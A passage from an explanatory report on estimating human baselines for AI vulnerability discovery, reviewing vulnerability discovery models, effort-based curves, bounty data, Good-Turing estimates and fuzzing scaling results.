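The people who proposed these models also ran most of the early tests. In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013), Nguyen and Massacci independently tested eight models on 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. Because sources disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, they counted in up to five ways per release, which produced 96 data sets. From these they took 4,063 samples, each a monthly running total that starts at the release date and ends at least six months later. They fitted every model to every sample, for a total of 32,504 curves.

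They judged each fit by a chi-square test, which measures the gaps between the actual and fitted totals. A good fit (a p-value of 0.80 or more) scored 1, a failed fit (below 0.05) scored 0, and an inconclusive fit (anything between) scored 0.5. They rejected a model if its average score was below 0.5. The logistic model, for example, had 1,526 good and 1,463 inconclusive fits in 3,895 samples, for a score of 0.58.

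- Anderson's model and Rescorla's linear trend scored below 0.5 at every age.
- The other six models were adequate for a release's first 12 months.
- From 12 to 36 months, the logistic model and two other S-shaped models were the most reliable.
- After about 48 months, every model scored below 0.5.

Nguyen and Massacci tested prediction by fitting each curve to the record up to a given month, then comparing the unchanged curve with the record 3, 6, 12 or 24 months later. The straight line predicted best for releases 6 to 12 months old, and the logistic model predicted best for older releases, up to three years. The later journal version, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), reports the same pattern. No model predicted adequately 24 months ahead.

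The straight line's win was narrow in places. For young releases and forecasts of a year, its score was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.5 pass mark, while every other model scored below 0.5. The test was also lenient. The longer record still included the months to which the curve had been fitted, so describing the past well could raise its score. Even so, all the curves failed at 24 months.

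An evaluator could therefore defend a straight-line forecast for a recent browser release over the next few months. But AI systems now find many bugs in code that is decades old, far older than the code on which any of these discovery models worked. Nguyen and Massacci also caution that their results may not hold for other kinds of software, such as operating systems.

Forecasts for all software together are uncertain too. In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast between 30,012 and 117,673 CVE records for the year (90% interval), according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). Only a very large surge would fall outside that range.

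### Do the bugs run out?

For mature software, the choice between a flat and a falling discovery curve depends on whether years of searching leave noticeably fewer bugs to find. Rescorla tested this with the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He first followed four systems from their release, counting the vulnerabilities found each quarter and fitting a straight line to the counts.

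| System | Release | Vulnerabilities | Change in quarterly finds, per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of these trends was statistically significant, and exponential curves did no better. Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities produced a downward curve, with a half-life of about two and a half years, but he considered this result biased towards showing depletion. Programs from 2000, for instance, were still too new to contain five-year-old bugs.

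Rescorla concluded that the data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery, in which case the supply of bugs would be practically endless. The data could not exclude a steep fall either. The Red Hat trend implies a drop from about 8 finds a quarter to about 2 in under three years, but with 51 bugs such a drop could not be distinguished from noise. The Windows NT and Solaris records are better evidence for a constant rate, since each has more than 100 bugs over nearly seven years.

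In 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* challenged this result with more careful data. ICAT often omitted the older versions that a bug affected, which made the bug look newer than it was. Ozment and Schechter instead traced each bug through the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They studied 15 versions, from May 1998 to November 2005, and found 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were "foundational", meaning that they were already in the first version studied.

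Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43.1 to 72.9 and 17.6 to 38.4, do not overlap. A Laplace test for trend also showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability growth models, and only a logarithmic one passed their tests of fit and prediction. In that model, the expected rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024.

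They estimated from the same model that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities. This estimate is weaker evidence than the fall in the rate, because a logarithmic curve never levels off and so doesn't give a total number of vulnerabilities. The rate also fell slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the foundational vulnerabilities.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The decline in OpenBSD's discovery rate took six years to become significant, and Rescorla had only about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat. The short records don't explain the flat rates for Windows NT and Solaris, but people may have searched those systems harder as more organisations came to rely on them. Some of the OpenBSD decline could also reflect fading interest rather than a shortage of bugs, because Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many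 people were searching or how skilled they were. They also counted some patches that fixed several flaws as one vulnerability, which they acknowledge could exaggerate depletion.

Later work suggests that the rate of discovery declined, at least for OpenBSD. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020. Of these, 114 were found after the period that Ozment and Schechter had studied, or about 8 a year, compared with about 20 a year during that period. Shi, Zou and colleagues concluded that both OpenBSD and Firefox had become more secure with age, but that developers were not necessarily writing safer new code.

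Depletion matters more the further ahead an evaluator forecasts. The table extends the OpenBSD record for foundational vulnerabilities in three ways. It uses an invented total of 20 such vulnerabilities found by people and an AI system together in a single year, ten years after the study.

| Assumption about human finds | Finds a year at the end of the study | Finds a year ten years later | Uplift if the total is then 20 |
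|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at the study's average | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Ozment and Schechter's logarithmic curve | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Exponential decline at the same average pace | 9 | 3 | 17 |

If Rescorla's constant rate is right, people would have kept finding bugs at the old pace, and the uplift is only about half of what the declining curves suggest. Early estimates of the decline can also be wrong. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, from a year before the OpenBSD study, used a smaller data set from the same system. The later study's larger data set showed that depletion began later and went more slowly than Ozment had thought. A forecast from the smaller data set would have set the human baseline too low and overstated how much any later AI system added.

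### Code that keeps changing

All these curves describe a fixed body of code, but developers keep adding to most software. Later versions of OpenBSD introduced 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities. Nguyen and Massacci note that 30% or more of the code in a new version of Firefox could differ from the previous version, and that combining two versions produced a trend that neither had alone.

New code can completely hide depletion in the discovery record. If developers add c bugs a year and people find a share b of the remaining bugs each year, the number remaining settles at c/b. People then find c bugs a year for as long as developers keep adding them, so the record is as flat as it would be with an endless supply. With invented values of 20 for c and 0.2 for b, 100 bugs remain and people find 20 a year. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) uses a replenishing supply of this kind to model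 software that developers update continuously.

Even if the forecast of 20 a year is right, the uplift would not last. If an AI system found all 100 remaining bugs in one year, the uplift would be about 80. The next year, only the 20 or so new bugs would be left to find, which is no more than people would have found without AI.

Following only the bugs that were in the code at the start, as Ozment and Schechter did, avoids this problem. But it requires the source code and much manual work, because public databases are unreliable about which versions a bug affects. Nguyen (2014), in *Empirical Methods for Evaluating Vulnerability Models*, found that these databases attributed a significant number of vulnerabilities to old browser versions whose code showed no sign of them. Such errors make old code appear to yield more bugs than it did, which raises the human baseline and hides some of the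 AI's uplift.

### Changes in what people count

A forecast is also useless if past bugs and the AI's finds are counted in different units. Nguyen and Massacci describe a memory flaw in Firefox 13 that appeared as one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US National Vulnerability Database. An evaluator who fitted a curve to advisories but counted an AI system's finds in the bug tracker could triple the total without any extra discoveries.

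The unit can also change within one database, when more organisations gain the right to issue records or existing ones start recording flaws they used to fix quietly. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed almost all of an early overshoot in that year's CVE records to two organisations.

### Time is not effort

Most of the models use calendar time because nobody recorded how hard people were searching. Rescorla acknowledged that his only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he was trying to explain. If half the searchers leave a program, finds may halve, and the curve will look as if the bugs are running out. If a vendor raises its rewards, finds may jump. Google received about 13 more bugs a month after it raised rewards in 2024, and anyone using a curve fitted to the earlier months would have attributed most of them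 to any AI system introduced at the same time.

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and found that the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. It is unclear which caused which, since a wave of bugs also brings in more people to fix them, but a constant number of contributors is a poor assumption.

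Human methods change too. Rescorla points out that when somebody discovers a new type of flaw, people may quickly find many examples of it and then run out of easy ones. A smooth curve can't predict when the next burst will come, and people might still have had one without AI.

Alhazmi and Malaiya had also built a model that replaces calendar time with a measure of use. It fitted well, but they say the data it needs can be very hard to collect.

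Calendar time misleads most for neglected code. If people reported two bugs in a printer program in ten years, any reasonable curve predicts about one more in the next five. That may be an excellent forecast if search effort stays the same, but a program with three bugs could have the same record as one with 3,000 that nobody had seriously searched. If an AI system then finds 200, almost all of them count as uplift, and we can't tell from the curve how many a competent person would have found in a month on the same code.

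## How can search effort be built into the forecast?

An evaluator can avoid the problems with calendar time by plotting the bugs found against the effort people spent looking for them. Ten years in which nobody examined the printer software then count as zero effort, so the lack of finds is no longer evidence that the software is clean.

### The effort curve

The Goel-Okumoto curve needs only a change of variable. Let E be the total search effort so far, in researcher-months (one skilled person working for one month). Let N be the number of bugs that a given method of searching could ever reach, and b its rate of finding each one per unit of effort. The formula then becomes:

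Expected finds = N(1 − e^(−bE))

In this model, the timing of the effort doesn't affect the expected number of finds. Fifty researcher-months produce the same expected number whether one person works for fifty months or fifty people work for one month. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) uses a general version of the model in which the rate varies over time, and its solution also depends only on the accumulated rate.

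Engineers have long built test effort into forecasts of ordinary software faults. Musa's execution-time model replaces calendar time with the processor time that tests use. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) calls this model the first attempt to account for varying test effort, and notes that its formula is mathematically the same as Goel and Okumoto's.

In an invented example, N is 200, b is 0.01 per researcher-month, and people have spent 50 researcher-months searching a program. They should have found about 79 bugs, which leaves about 121 unfound.

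- Ten more researcher-months: 121.3 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or about 11.5 bugs
- Forty more researcher-months: 121.3 × (1 − e^(−0.4)), or about 40 bugs

If an AI system now finds 60 of the remaining bugs, it has found 5.2 times as many as people would have found in ten researcher-months, but only 1.5 times as many as they would have found in forty. The fair comparison depends on how much human work the cost of the AI search would have bought. If the search cost $400,000, that money would pay for ten researcher-months at $40,000 each or forty at $10,000 each. People would need about 68 researcher-months to find 60 bugs.

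The ratio of finds also understates the difference in speed, because a fast searcher soon has fewer bugs left to find. To find 60 bugs with the equivalent of ten researcher-months, the AI system needs a rate b of about 0.068, which is 6.8 times the human rate, although the ratio of finds is only 5.2.

### Why finds alone cannot separate skill from effort

In the effort curve, b and E appear only as a product. A b of 0.01 with 50 researcher-months gives 79 finds, as does 0.02 with 25 or 0.005 with 100. We cannot tell which pair is right from a discovery record, however long or accurate it is. Huynh meets a similar problem in the general equation and fixes one parameter in advance to avoid claiming that the data can identify all of them.

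The problem matters less for a status-quo baseline than for an equal-effort one. A status-quo baseline requires only a forecast of the product of b and E, since it doesn't matter whether people would have found 20 bugs through long hours or great skill. An equal-effort baseline changes E, so it requires an estimate of b on its own.

Recording effort solves the problem in principle. In the example, the first researcher-month yields about 2 bugs, and after 50 researcher-months the yield has fallen to 1.21. The formula for the yield is bN × e^(−bE), so the rate of decline gives b:

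- b = ln(2 ÷ 1.21) ÷ 50, or about 0.01
- N = 2 ÷ 0.01, or 200

This calculation treats all bugs as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that 100 of the 200 bugs have a b of 0.02 and the other 100 have a b of 0.002. People find the easy ones first, so the yield falls faster, from 2.2 bugs per researcher-month to 0.92 after 50 researcher-months. The same calculation then estimates N at about 126 and the number of bugs remaining at about 53, when 127 actually remain.

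The error hardly affects a short forecast. For ten more researcher-months, the fitted curve predicts 8.4 bugs and the true expectation is 8.5. But if an AI system found 90 more bugs, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that people could never have found most of the excess over 53, when they just hadn't searched long enough.

The rate b can also rise as people get to know a program. According to *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), the time it takes to find a program's first vulnerability depends mainly on how familiar the searchers are with the system. This learning can hide depletion, because searchers become more efficient while the supply of easy bugs shrinks.

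### Finding bugs faster or reaching more of them

An AI system can beat people by raising b, so that it finds the same bugs with less effort, or by raising N, so that it finds bugs the human method would never reach. In a short search the two can look identical. The table continues the invented example with two AI systems that each find 60 bugs for the cost of ten researcher-months. System A has a b of 0.068 and can reach the same 200 bugs as people. System B has the human b of 0.01 but can reach 709 bugs.

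| Further effort, in researcher-months or equal cost | People | System A (higher b) | System B (higher N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 22 | 90 | 114 |
| 100 | 77 | 121 | 399 |

As the budget grows, System A's advantage over people shrinks from 5.2 times to 1.6 times because both are exhausting the same supply of bugs, while System B's advantage stays at 5.2 times. An evaluator with the resources for a longer comparison could therefore learn which kind of improvement an AI system offers. Checking how many of the bugs it finds also turn up in separate human searches would help too.

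A vendor could replace System A by hiring more people, but no amount of ordinary human searching would find most of System B's bugs. A higher N may not remain exclusive to the AI system, because people can learn to look for an unfamiliar kind of flaw once they have seen the system's published examples.

Human searchers have raised N this way before, by discovering new classes of flaw. *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007) gives the example of integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it.

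Such discoveries also violate the assumption that people find each bug independently. If a developer copied the same mistake into twenty places, finding one copy makes the other nineteen easy to find. Ozment suggests counting the original discovery as a single "detection event", however many bugs follow from it. This matters for AI systems because one method Anthropic describes is searching for unfixed bugs similar to a known one. An AI system's 60 bugs could come from 60 separate insights or from 10, and an evaluator has to apply the same counting rule to the bugs humans find.

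### Using the number of users as a proxy

Public vulnerability reports do not record search effort, so Alhazmi and Malaiya built their usage-based model on the assumption that effort rises with a system's installed base, meaning the number of computers that run it. Malaiya, in *Security Vulnerabilities*, gives the formula for effort as:

E = Σ(Uᵢ × Pᵢ)

Here Uᵢ is the number of internet users in period i and Pᵢ is the system's market share. With monthly data, E is the total number of user-months. If 200 million people are online and 30% of them use a system, one month adds 60 million user-months. The expected number of vulnerabilities is then:

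y = B(1 − e^(−λE))

This is the effort curve again, with B in place of N and λ in place of b. Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted it to the records for two versions of Windows. The table adds the amount of use, 0.693 ÷ λ, at which each fitted curve reaches half its final total.

| System | B | λ per million user-months | Use needed to find half of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 98 | 37 | 0.000505 | 1,370 million user-months |
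| Windows NT 4.0 | 108 | 0.003061 | 226 million user-months |

Both curves easily passed a chi-square test of fit, with p-values of almost 1 for Windows 98 and 0.985 for NT 4.0. But the logistic curve, which uses only calendar time, also passed easily for both systems, so a good fit is weak evidence that use tracks search effort. The fitted totals also greatly underestimated how many bugs people would eventually find. They were 37 for Windows 98 and 108 for NT 4.0, but Malaiya lists 84 and 162 known vulnerabilities. One likely reason is that people who search newer versions of Windows also find flaws in code shared with older versions.

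A more basic weakness is that an evaluator cannot take the fitted rate from one system and apply it to another. Per user-month, people found each remaining bug in NT 4.0 about six times as fast as in Windows 98. Users' skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. NT 4.0 was widely used on business servers, which may have attracted more searchers for each user, or its bugs may have been easier to find.

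Malaiya (2020), in *Quantitative Security*, reasons that a steady market share implies a steady number of people looking for vulnerabilities. Ozment objects that no evidence supports using the number of users this way. The share of users who look for bugs may vary, and searchers may prefer software that is popular among their peers or in the news.

For neglected code, the proxy could be badly wrong. Suppose a printer driver runs on 100 million computers and so gains 1,200 million user-months in a year. The rate fitted to Windows 98 would predict that people find 45% of the driver's reachable bugs in that year, even if nobody had examined it. An evaluator who relied on this figure would mistake neglected code for well-searched code and credit the AI system with far too much skill.

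*E-WBM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) builds an effort-based model around a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In tests on eight operating systems, the model predicted later vulnerabilities with significantly less error than Alhazmi and Malaiya's effort model. But lower forecasting error doesn't show how many skilled people were searching, and an equal-effort baseline requires that information.

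### Recording what testers did

Testers who control the whole search can record their own effort. Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues (2022) did this in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, using a covariate model, which relates the number of flaws found to measurements of the searchers' activity. They tested OWASP Juice Shop, a mock online shop deliberately built with flaws for people to practise finding.

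The work took eight intervals of about five hours each and produced 43 vulnerabilities. For each interval, Sorrentino and colleagues recorded the seconds attributed to three activities: the scanner ZAP, the web-testing tool Burp Suite, and manual inspection. The model converts these into a single quantity of effort:

Effort in an interval = e^(β₁Z + β₂S + β₃M)

Z, S and M are the seconds spent on ZAP, Burp Suite and manual inspection. The β values are fitted and set how much a second of each activity counts. A five-hour interval with no recorded seconds still has an effort of 1, to allow for other work done in that time.

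The model then gives each interval a baseline chance h of finding any particular remaining bug. With effort g, the chance of missing that bug is (1 − h)^g. If h never changes, multiplying the chances of missing it over all the intervals gives:

Expected finds = N(1 − (1 − h)^(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ))

This is the effort curve where b = −ln(1 − h) and E is the sum of the weighted efforts. Sorrentino and colleagues tried this version and seven others in which h changes from one interval to the next.

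They compared the predictions with those of the logistic model, which they ran once with equal five-hour intervals and once with total recorded seconds in place of time. They fitted every model to the first seven intervals and predicted the running total after the eighth, in which they found 3 vulnerabilities. They report squared errors, which the table converts to bugs.

| Model | Error in predicted total, in bugs |
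|---|---|
| Logistic, equal intervals | 2.4 |
| Logistic, total recorded seconds | 1.3 |
| Covariate, constant h | 1.6 |
| Covariate, best of eight versions | 0.3 |
| Covariate, worst of eight versions | 3.0 |

The best covariate models predicted the last interval more accurately than the logistic model and did better on measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that covariate models significantly outperform the logistic model, but five of the eight covariate versions predicted the last interval less accurately than the logistic model with recorded seconds. The two most accurate versions had five and six adjustable parameters for only seven intervals of data, and a single held-out interval with 3 finds is too little evidence that they would be as accurate again.

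The comparison between the two logistic models is more informative because they have the same number of parameters. Replacing equal intervals with recorded seconds cut the error from 2.4 bugs to 1.3. Even this improvement is suspect, because the finds partly determined the recorded effort. For manual inspection, Sorrentino and colleagues timed themselves repeating the steps that led to bugs they had already found. For ZAP, they checked the logs for how long the scan had taken to find each confirmed bug.

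The recorded seconds add up to 43 minutes out of about 40 hours of work. They leave out most unsuccessful searching, and intervals with more finds tend to have more recorded time because there were more finds to time. A real forecaster also would not know the next interval's recorded time in advance.

The design would still suit an AI evaluation if testers recorded all their time, including time that produced nothing. The AI system could be added to the model as a fourth activity, and its β would measure how much its work added on the same target. To estimate that β separately, the testers would have to vary the AI's use independently of everything else. If they always ran the AI system and the scanner together, it would be impossible to tell from the data which one had found the bugs faster.

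### Choosing a unit of effort

Logged hours are the most direct measure of human effort, but they count a novice's hour the same as an expert's. Ozment thinks accurate figures for past searches are probably unobtainable, because so many finders work outside the vendor. An evaluator who commissions a new search can require time logs and record each person's experience. The logs should include time spent setting up the software and checking false alarms, since the AI's budget should cover those tasks too.

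The number of active hunters is easier to obtain. Sorrentino and colleagues mention one earlier model based on the number of reporters and another that combines the labour required with the share of the software that it covers. But hunters are usually counted only when they report something. If an easy class of bugs produces fifty successful reports from people who were already searching, the measured number of active hunters rises even though effort has not.

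Counting all submissions, including invalid ones, would capture some failed searches. This worked better before 2025. Wang and colleagues note that people began using AI tools that year to write large numbers of worthless bug reports. The number of submissions now depends on how easily people can produce text as well as how hard they search.

Bounty payments are a poor measure of effort, and a market price for the next undiscovered bug would be more useful. Ozment and Schechter describe Schechter's earlier proposal for a market in vulnerability reports, where prices would approximate the labour cost of finding a bug. In the invented example, the first bug takes about 0.5 researcher-months to find, and after 50 researcher-months of searching, the next takes 0.82. At $10,000 per researcher-month, the price would rise from about $5,000 to $8,200. But when Ozment and Schechter wrote in 2006,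 the organisations that bought vulnerabilities did not share their prices.

Processor-hours are easy to record for fuzzing, but how many bugs they find depends on the work people did beforehand. A thousand processor-hours may find few bugs if the fuzzer can't get past a program's first check on its input, and many more after an engineer spends a week fixing that problem. Counting only processor-hours would credit the engineer's work to the machine.

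A language model's search effort can be measured in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads or writes, much as a person's can be measured in hours. Token counts are useful for comparing runs of the same model. They are less reliable for comparing different models, because a stronger model may find more bugs with fewer tokens, just as a more skilled researcher may find more in fewer hours. There is also no natural way to convert tokens into researcher-hours.

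An evaluator can compare the search effort of people, fuzzers and AI systems in money, provided that every budget includes labour, failed runs and the work of confirming bugs. Because prices change, the evaluator should also report the quantities used, such as hours and tokens, so that readers can repeat the comparison at other prices.

### Using a reward change to measure the yield of effort

Even with good time logs, dividing bugs by hours can mislead, because hunters spend more time on programs where they expect easy finds. The programs with the most effort may therefore also have the most bugs per hour, and a simple comparison between programs would then exaggerate what extra effort achieves.

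Economists deal with this kind of problem by looking for an instrument, an outside change that affects the outcome only through the quantity they want to study. A higher bounty could serve as an instrument for search effort. It gives people a reason to search more, but by itself it doesn't make the bugs easier to find or the searchers more skilled. The yield of the extra effort is then:

Extra bugs per unit of effort = change in bugs found ÷ change in effort

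In the invented example, suppose that after the first 50 researcher-months, hunters would normally spend another 4 on the program over the next quarter and find 4.76 bugs. A higher reward leads them to spend 10 and find 11.54. The extra 6 researcher-months yielded 6.78 bugs, or 1.13 per researcher-month. An evaluator could use this yield to estimate an equal-effort baseline for a similar budget. The estimate would be too high for a much larger budget, since 40 researcher-months at 1.13 bugs each would give 45 bugs, while the curve gives 40.

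Monthly finds rose by 37% after Google's 2024 reward increase, but nobody recorded the hunters' hours, so this calculation lacks a measure of effort. If hunters had found only a small share of the available bugs, finds would be roughly proportional to productivity times effort (b × E). The rise could then reflect 37% more effort at the same productivity, 37% higher productivity with the same effort, or a 17% rise in both.

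Skill may also have changed. Wang and colleagues give three partial explanations for the unusually productive newcomers. The higher rewards may have attracted people with more experience or better tools, led newcomers to work harder, or drawn skilled researchers from other companies' programmes. Harder work would change effort alone, as the instrument requires, but better tools or more skilled people would raise b as well. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

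Following only the veterans would keep the group of searchers the same, but they moved towards the most sensitive targets after the increase, so they were searching different code with a different N. Comparing the same people on the same targets would avoid this, although it would leave fewer bugs to analyse.

A reward can also increase reports without extra searching. Someone who had already noticed a bug may decide it is now worth reporting, or may delay a report until an announced increase takes effect. The calculation would then count old discoveries as results of new effort and overstate the yield.

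If a vendor raises rewards because reports have fallen, as Google did for Chrome, and the remaining bugs are still getting harder to find, a before-and-after comparison will understate what the extra search effort achieved.

AI tools complicate any new experiment of this kind further, because a hunter who expects to earn more may spend more on a better model. A higher reward can therefore change hunters' tools as well as their hours. To measure the yield of human effort without AI, an evaluator would have to restrict the tools that hunters use, or at least record them. Randomly choosing which of several similar programs offer the higher reward would also rule out the possibility that vendors raised rewards where bugs had become scarce.

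## How can one tell how thoroughly code had been searched before?

For most existing software, nobody recorded how many hours people spent looking for bugs, so an evaluator has to infer how thoroughly it was searched from other evidence. This includes public records, such as audit reports and the names of past finders, and statistical evidence, such as the overlap between separate searches. If two separate searches of a program keep finding the same bugs, there are probably few others that either could find.

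### Audits, bounties and past finders

A record of professional audits shows that skilled people examined a program, but not how thoroughly. *What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a review using a language model confirmed 29 vulnerabilities in GlobaLeaks, a platform for whistleblowers, for about $3,140 in model fees. The platform had already gone through six independent audits in thirteen years. The auditors may have missed those flaws or examined other components, or the developers may have added some of the flaws after the last audit. Audit reports usually state the version, the dates and the parts examined. For each bug an AI system finds, an evaluator should therefore ask how many hours auditors spent on that component after the bug was introduced.

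A bounty programme's scope shows which products a vendor will pay for bugs in, and anything outside it probably gets less paid search. The size of the reward is a weaker sign, because it shows what the vendor would pay and not whether anyone tried to earn it. A large reward that nobody claims for years could mean that the software has very few bugs or that few hunters have the skills to search it. Google's increases in its Chrome rewards are more informative, because they came after reports from active hunters had fallen.

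CVE records and advisories make it easy to count the different people credited with finding a program's bugs. If 25 people found the last 30 bugs, the program has had fairly broad attention. If one person found all 30 in a month, the bugs probably came from a single campaign using one method. But credits leave out everyone who searched and found nothing, and in well-searched code that may be most of the people who searched.

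Evaluators sometimes use a single label to describe how thoroughly code had been searched. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, grade AI systems by how many of their results hold up, and reserve the top grade for systems that achieve expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. The label distinguishes such code from obscure printer software, but it can't be used to estimate how many bugs people would have found.

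### What the age of a bug shows

A bug that survived for twenty years may have been hard to find, or nobody may have looked for it. In the effort curve, a bug with discovery rate b survives E researcher-months of searching with probability e^(−bE), so its chance of survival depends only on the product bE. Suppose a browser bug with b = 0.0005 has survived 1,000 researcher-months, and a printer bug with b = 0.01 has survived 50. Both had a 61% chance of surviving, but the browser bug takes twenty times as much effort to find, and only finding that bug would be evidence of an unusually good searcher.

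Other bugs in the same code help separate the two explanations. If people found thirty flaws in a file over those twenty years and missed one, it was probably hard to see. If they found no others, the file was more likely neglected. Some old bugs were also harmless for most of the time they existed. A mistake in a file parser matters little while the program opens only its own files, but becomes a vulnerability when a developer connects the parser to the internet. The evaluator should then count the bug's age from that change.

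Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe bugs at least ten years old became several times as common in 2026, but age alone can't show how many of those bugs people had missed despite searching the code.

### Running a line is not examining it

Fuzzing leaves better records than human search does. Fuzzers commonly measure coverage, meaning which lines or branches of a program ran during testing. Code that no test input has reached has not been effectively fuzzed, even if the project has run fuzzers for years.

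High coverage is much weaker evidence that code has been well searched. Suppose a line copies a user's name into a space that holds 64 characters. The line can run a billion times on shorter names without failing, and the coverage report will mark it as tested. A fuzzer would expose the flaw only by producing a longer name. If the line has a logic bug, such as a missing permission check, even an input that triggers the bug may not expose it. A person who read either line once, with the right question in mind, might see the problem immediately.

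### Bugs as species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species in a forest, since they never know how many they have missed. Marcel Böhme's STADS model applies their statistics to fuzzing. Each input that a fuzzer generates is like an animal caught at random, and each bug (or branch, or other property of interest) is a species. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, give the expected number of species after n inputs as:

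S(n) = Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

Here pᵢ is the chance that a random input belongs to species i. If every species had the same p, this would be almost exactly the effort curve, with inputs in place of researcher-months. The model improves on that curve by allowing some bugs to be far rarer than others.

The model also allows an evaluator to estimate the chance that the next find will be new. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, is:

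Chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁ ÷ n

In this formula, n is the number of finds so far, counting repeats, and f₁ is the number of species, here bugs, found exactly once. Suppose a vendor has 200 valid reports of 90 different bugs, 30 of which only one person reported. The chance that the next report describes a new bug is then about 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. If every bug had been reported at least twice, f₁ would be zero and so would the estimate. To make this calculation, the vendor needs to keep duplicate reports, and bugs have to stay unrepaired long enough for other people to find them.

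The estimate doesn't show how many bugs remain. A 15% chance could come from 15 unfound bugs that each have a 1% chance of being next, or from 1,500 that each have a 0.01% chance. The estimate also applies only to more searching of the same kind.

An experiment in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) illustrates that last limit. An AI system scanned the same version of Pillow, a Python library for images, ten times with identical settings. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspicious locations. Together they reported 243, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. Leaving out one run at random would therefore lose 5.5 locations on average, so an eleventh run should add about 5 or 6 new ones. More runs could not have found 16 of the 21 vulnerabilities that people later disclosed and fixed in that version, because an earlier filtering step had not passed them to the language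 model. The low estimate for an eleventh run therefore does not show that the search was nearly complete.

False reports also distort the estimate. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran language models five times on the same code. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's own scanner also reports, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run, and nobody checked whether those 80 were real. If most were mistakes, the Good-Turing estimate would mainly measure how readily the models produce new mistakes. An evaluator should confirm each finding before counting it and match findings by cause, since Snyk's method counts one flaw reported at two different lines as two findings.

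### The exponential cost of fuzzing

A fuzzer finds common bugs early and then spends most of its time finding them again. Suppose one bug appears once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then adds about one bug, whether it is from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one billion to two billion.

Böhme and Falk tested whether real programs behave like this, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs:

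- **OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service:** 263 programs, six hours each, four repetitions, with the fuzzer LibFuzzer
- **Google's Fuzzer Test Suite:** 25 programs that each contain a known vulnerability, six hours each, 20 repetitions, also with LibFuzzer
- **Other open-source programs:** six programs, usually 96 hours each, ten repetitions, with the fuzzer AFL

They simulated larger fleets of machines by rescaling time, so that a bug found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that machines share their progress instantly and without overhead, which makes the results optimistic.

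In the test suite, each doubling of machines added a roughly constant number of vulnerabilities. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 98.6% of the variation in vulnerabilities found in one-minute campaigns and 97.3% in eight-minute ones. Adding machines was more effective for finding the same bugs faster. With 512 simulated machines, the time to reproduce 166 crashes fell from almost six hours to under a minute, though this follows directly from dividing the times by 512.

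Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that fuzzes on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then moves to 2.5 million machines and finds five more. After the company fixes those five, an attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzer should find at most five more. An evaluator who compares processor-hours will therefore greatly overstate differences in prior search, because a program with 100 times as much fuzzing as another has had fewer than seven extra doublings.

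The pattern did not hold for every program. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code than eight. In libxml2, a library for reading XML files, coverage rose suddenly after a long slow period, and a three-month run showed two separate straight-line phases. A fuzzer that has stopped finding anything may therefore still reach a new part of the program through a single chance input. The direct evidence on vulnerabilities also comes from only 25 known bugs.

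A searcher that reasons about code doesn't have to follow this curve, because its chance of finding a bug doesn't depend on how often random inputs trigger that bug. Suppose a program processes a file only if the first four bytes have one particular value. Random bytes pass that check about once in 4.3 billion attempts, while someone who reads the check can write the right bytes on the first try. Modern fuzzers can get past simple checks like this, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, says that elite researchers find bugs fuzzers can't, largely by reasoning through the source code (LWN's *Firefox* reproduces the statement). Years of fuzzing may therefore leave most of the bugs that a careful reader could find undiscovered.

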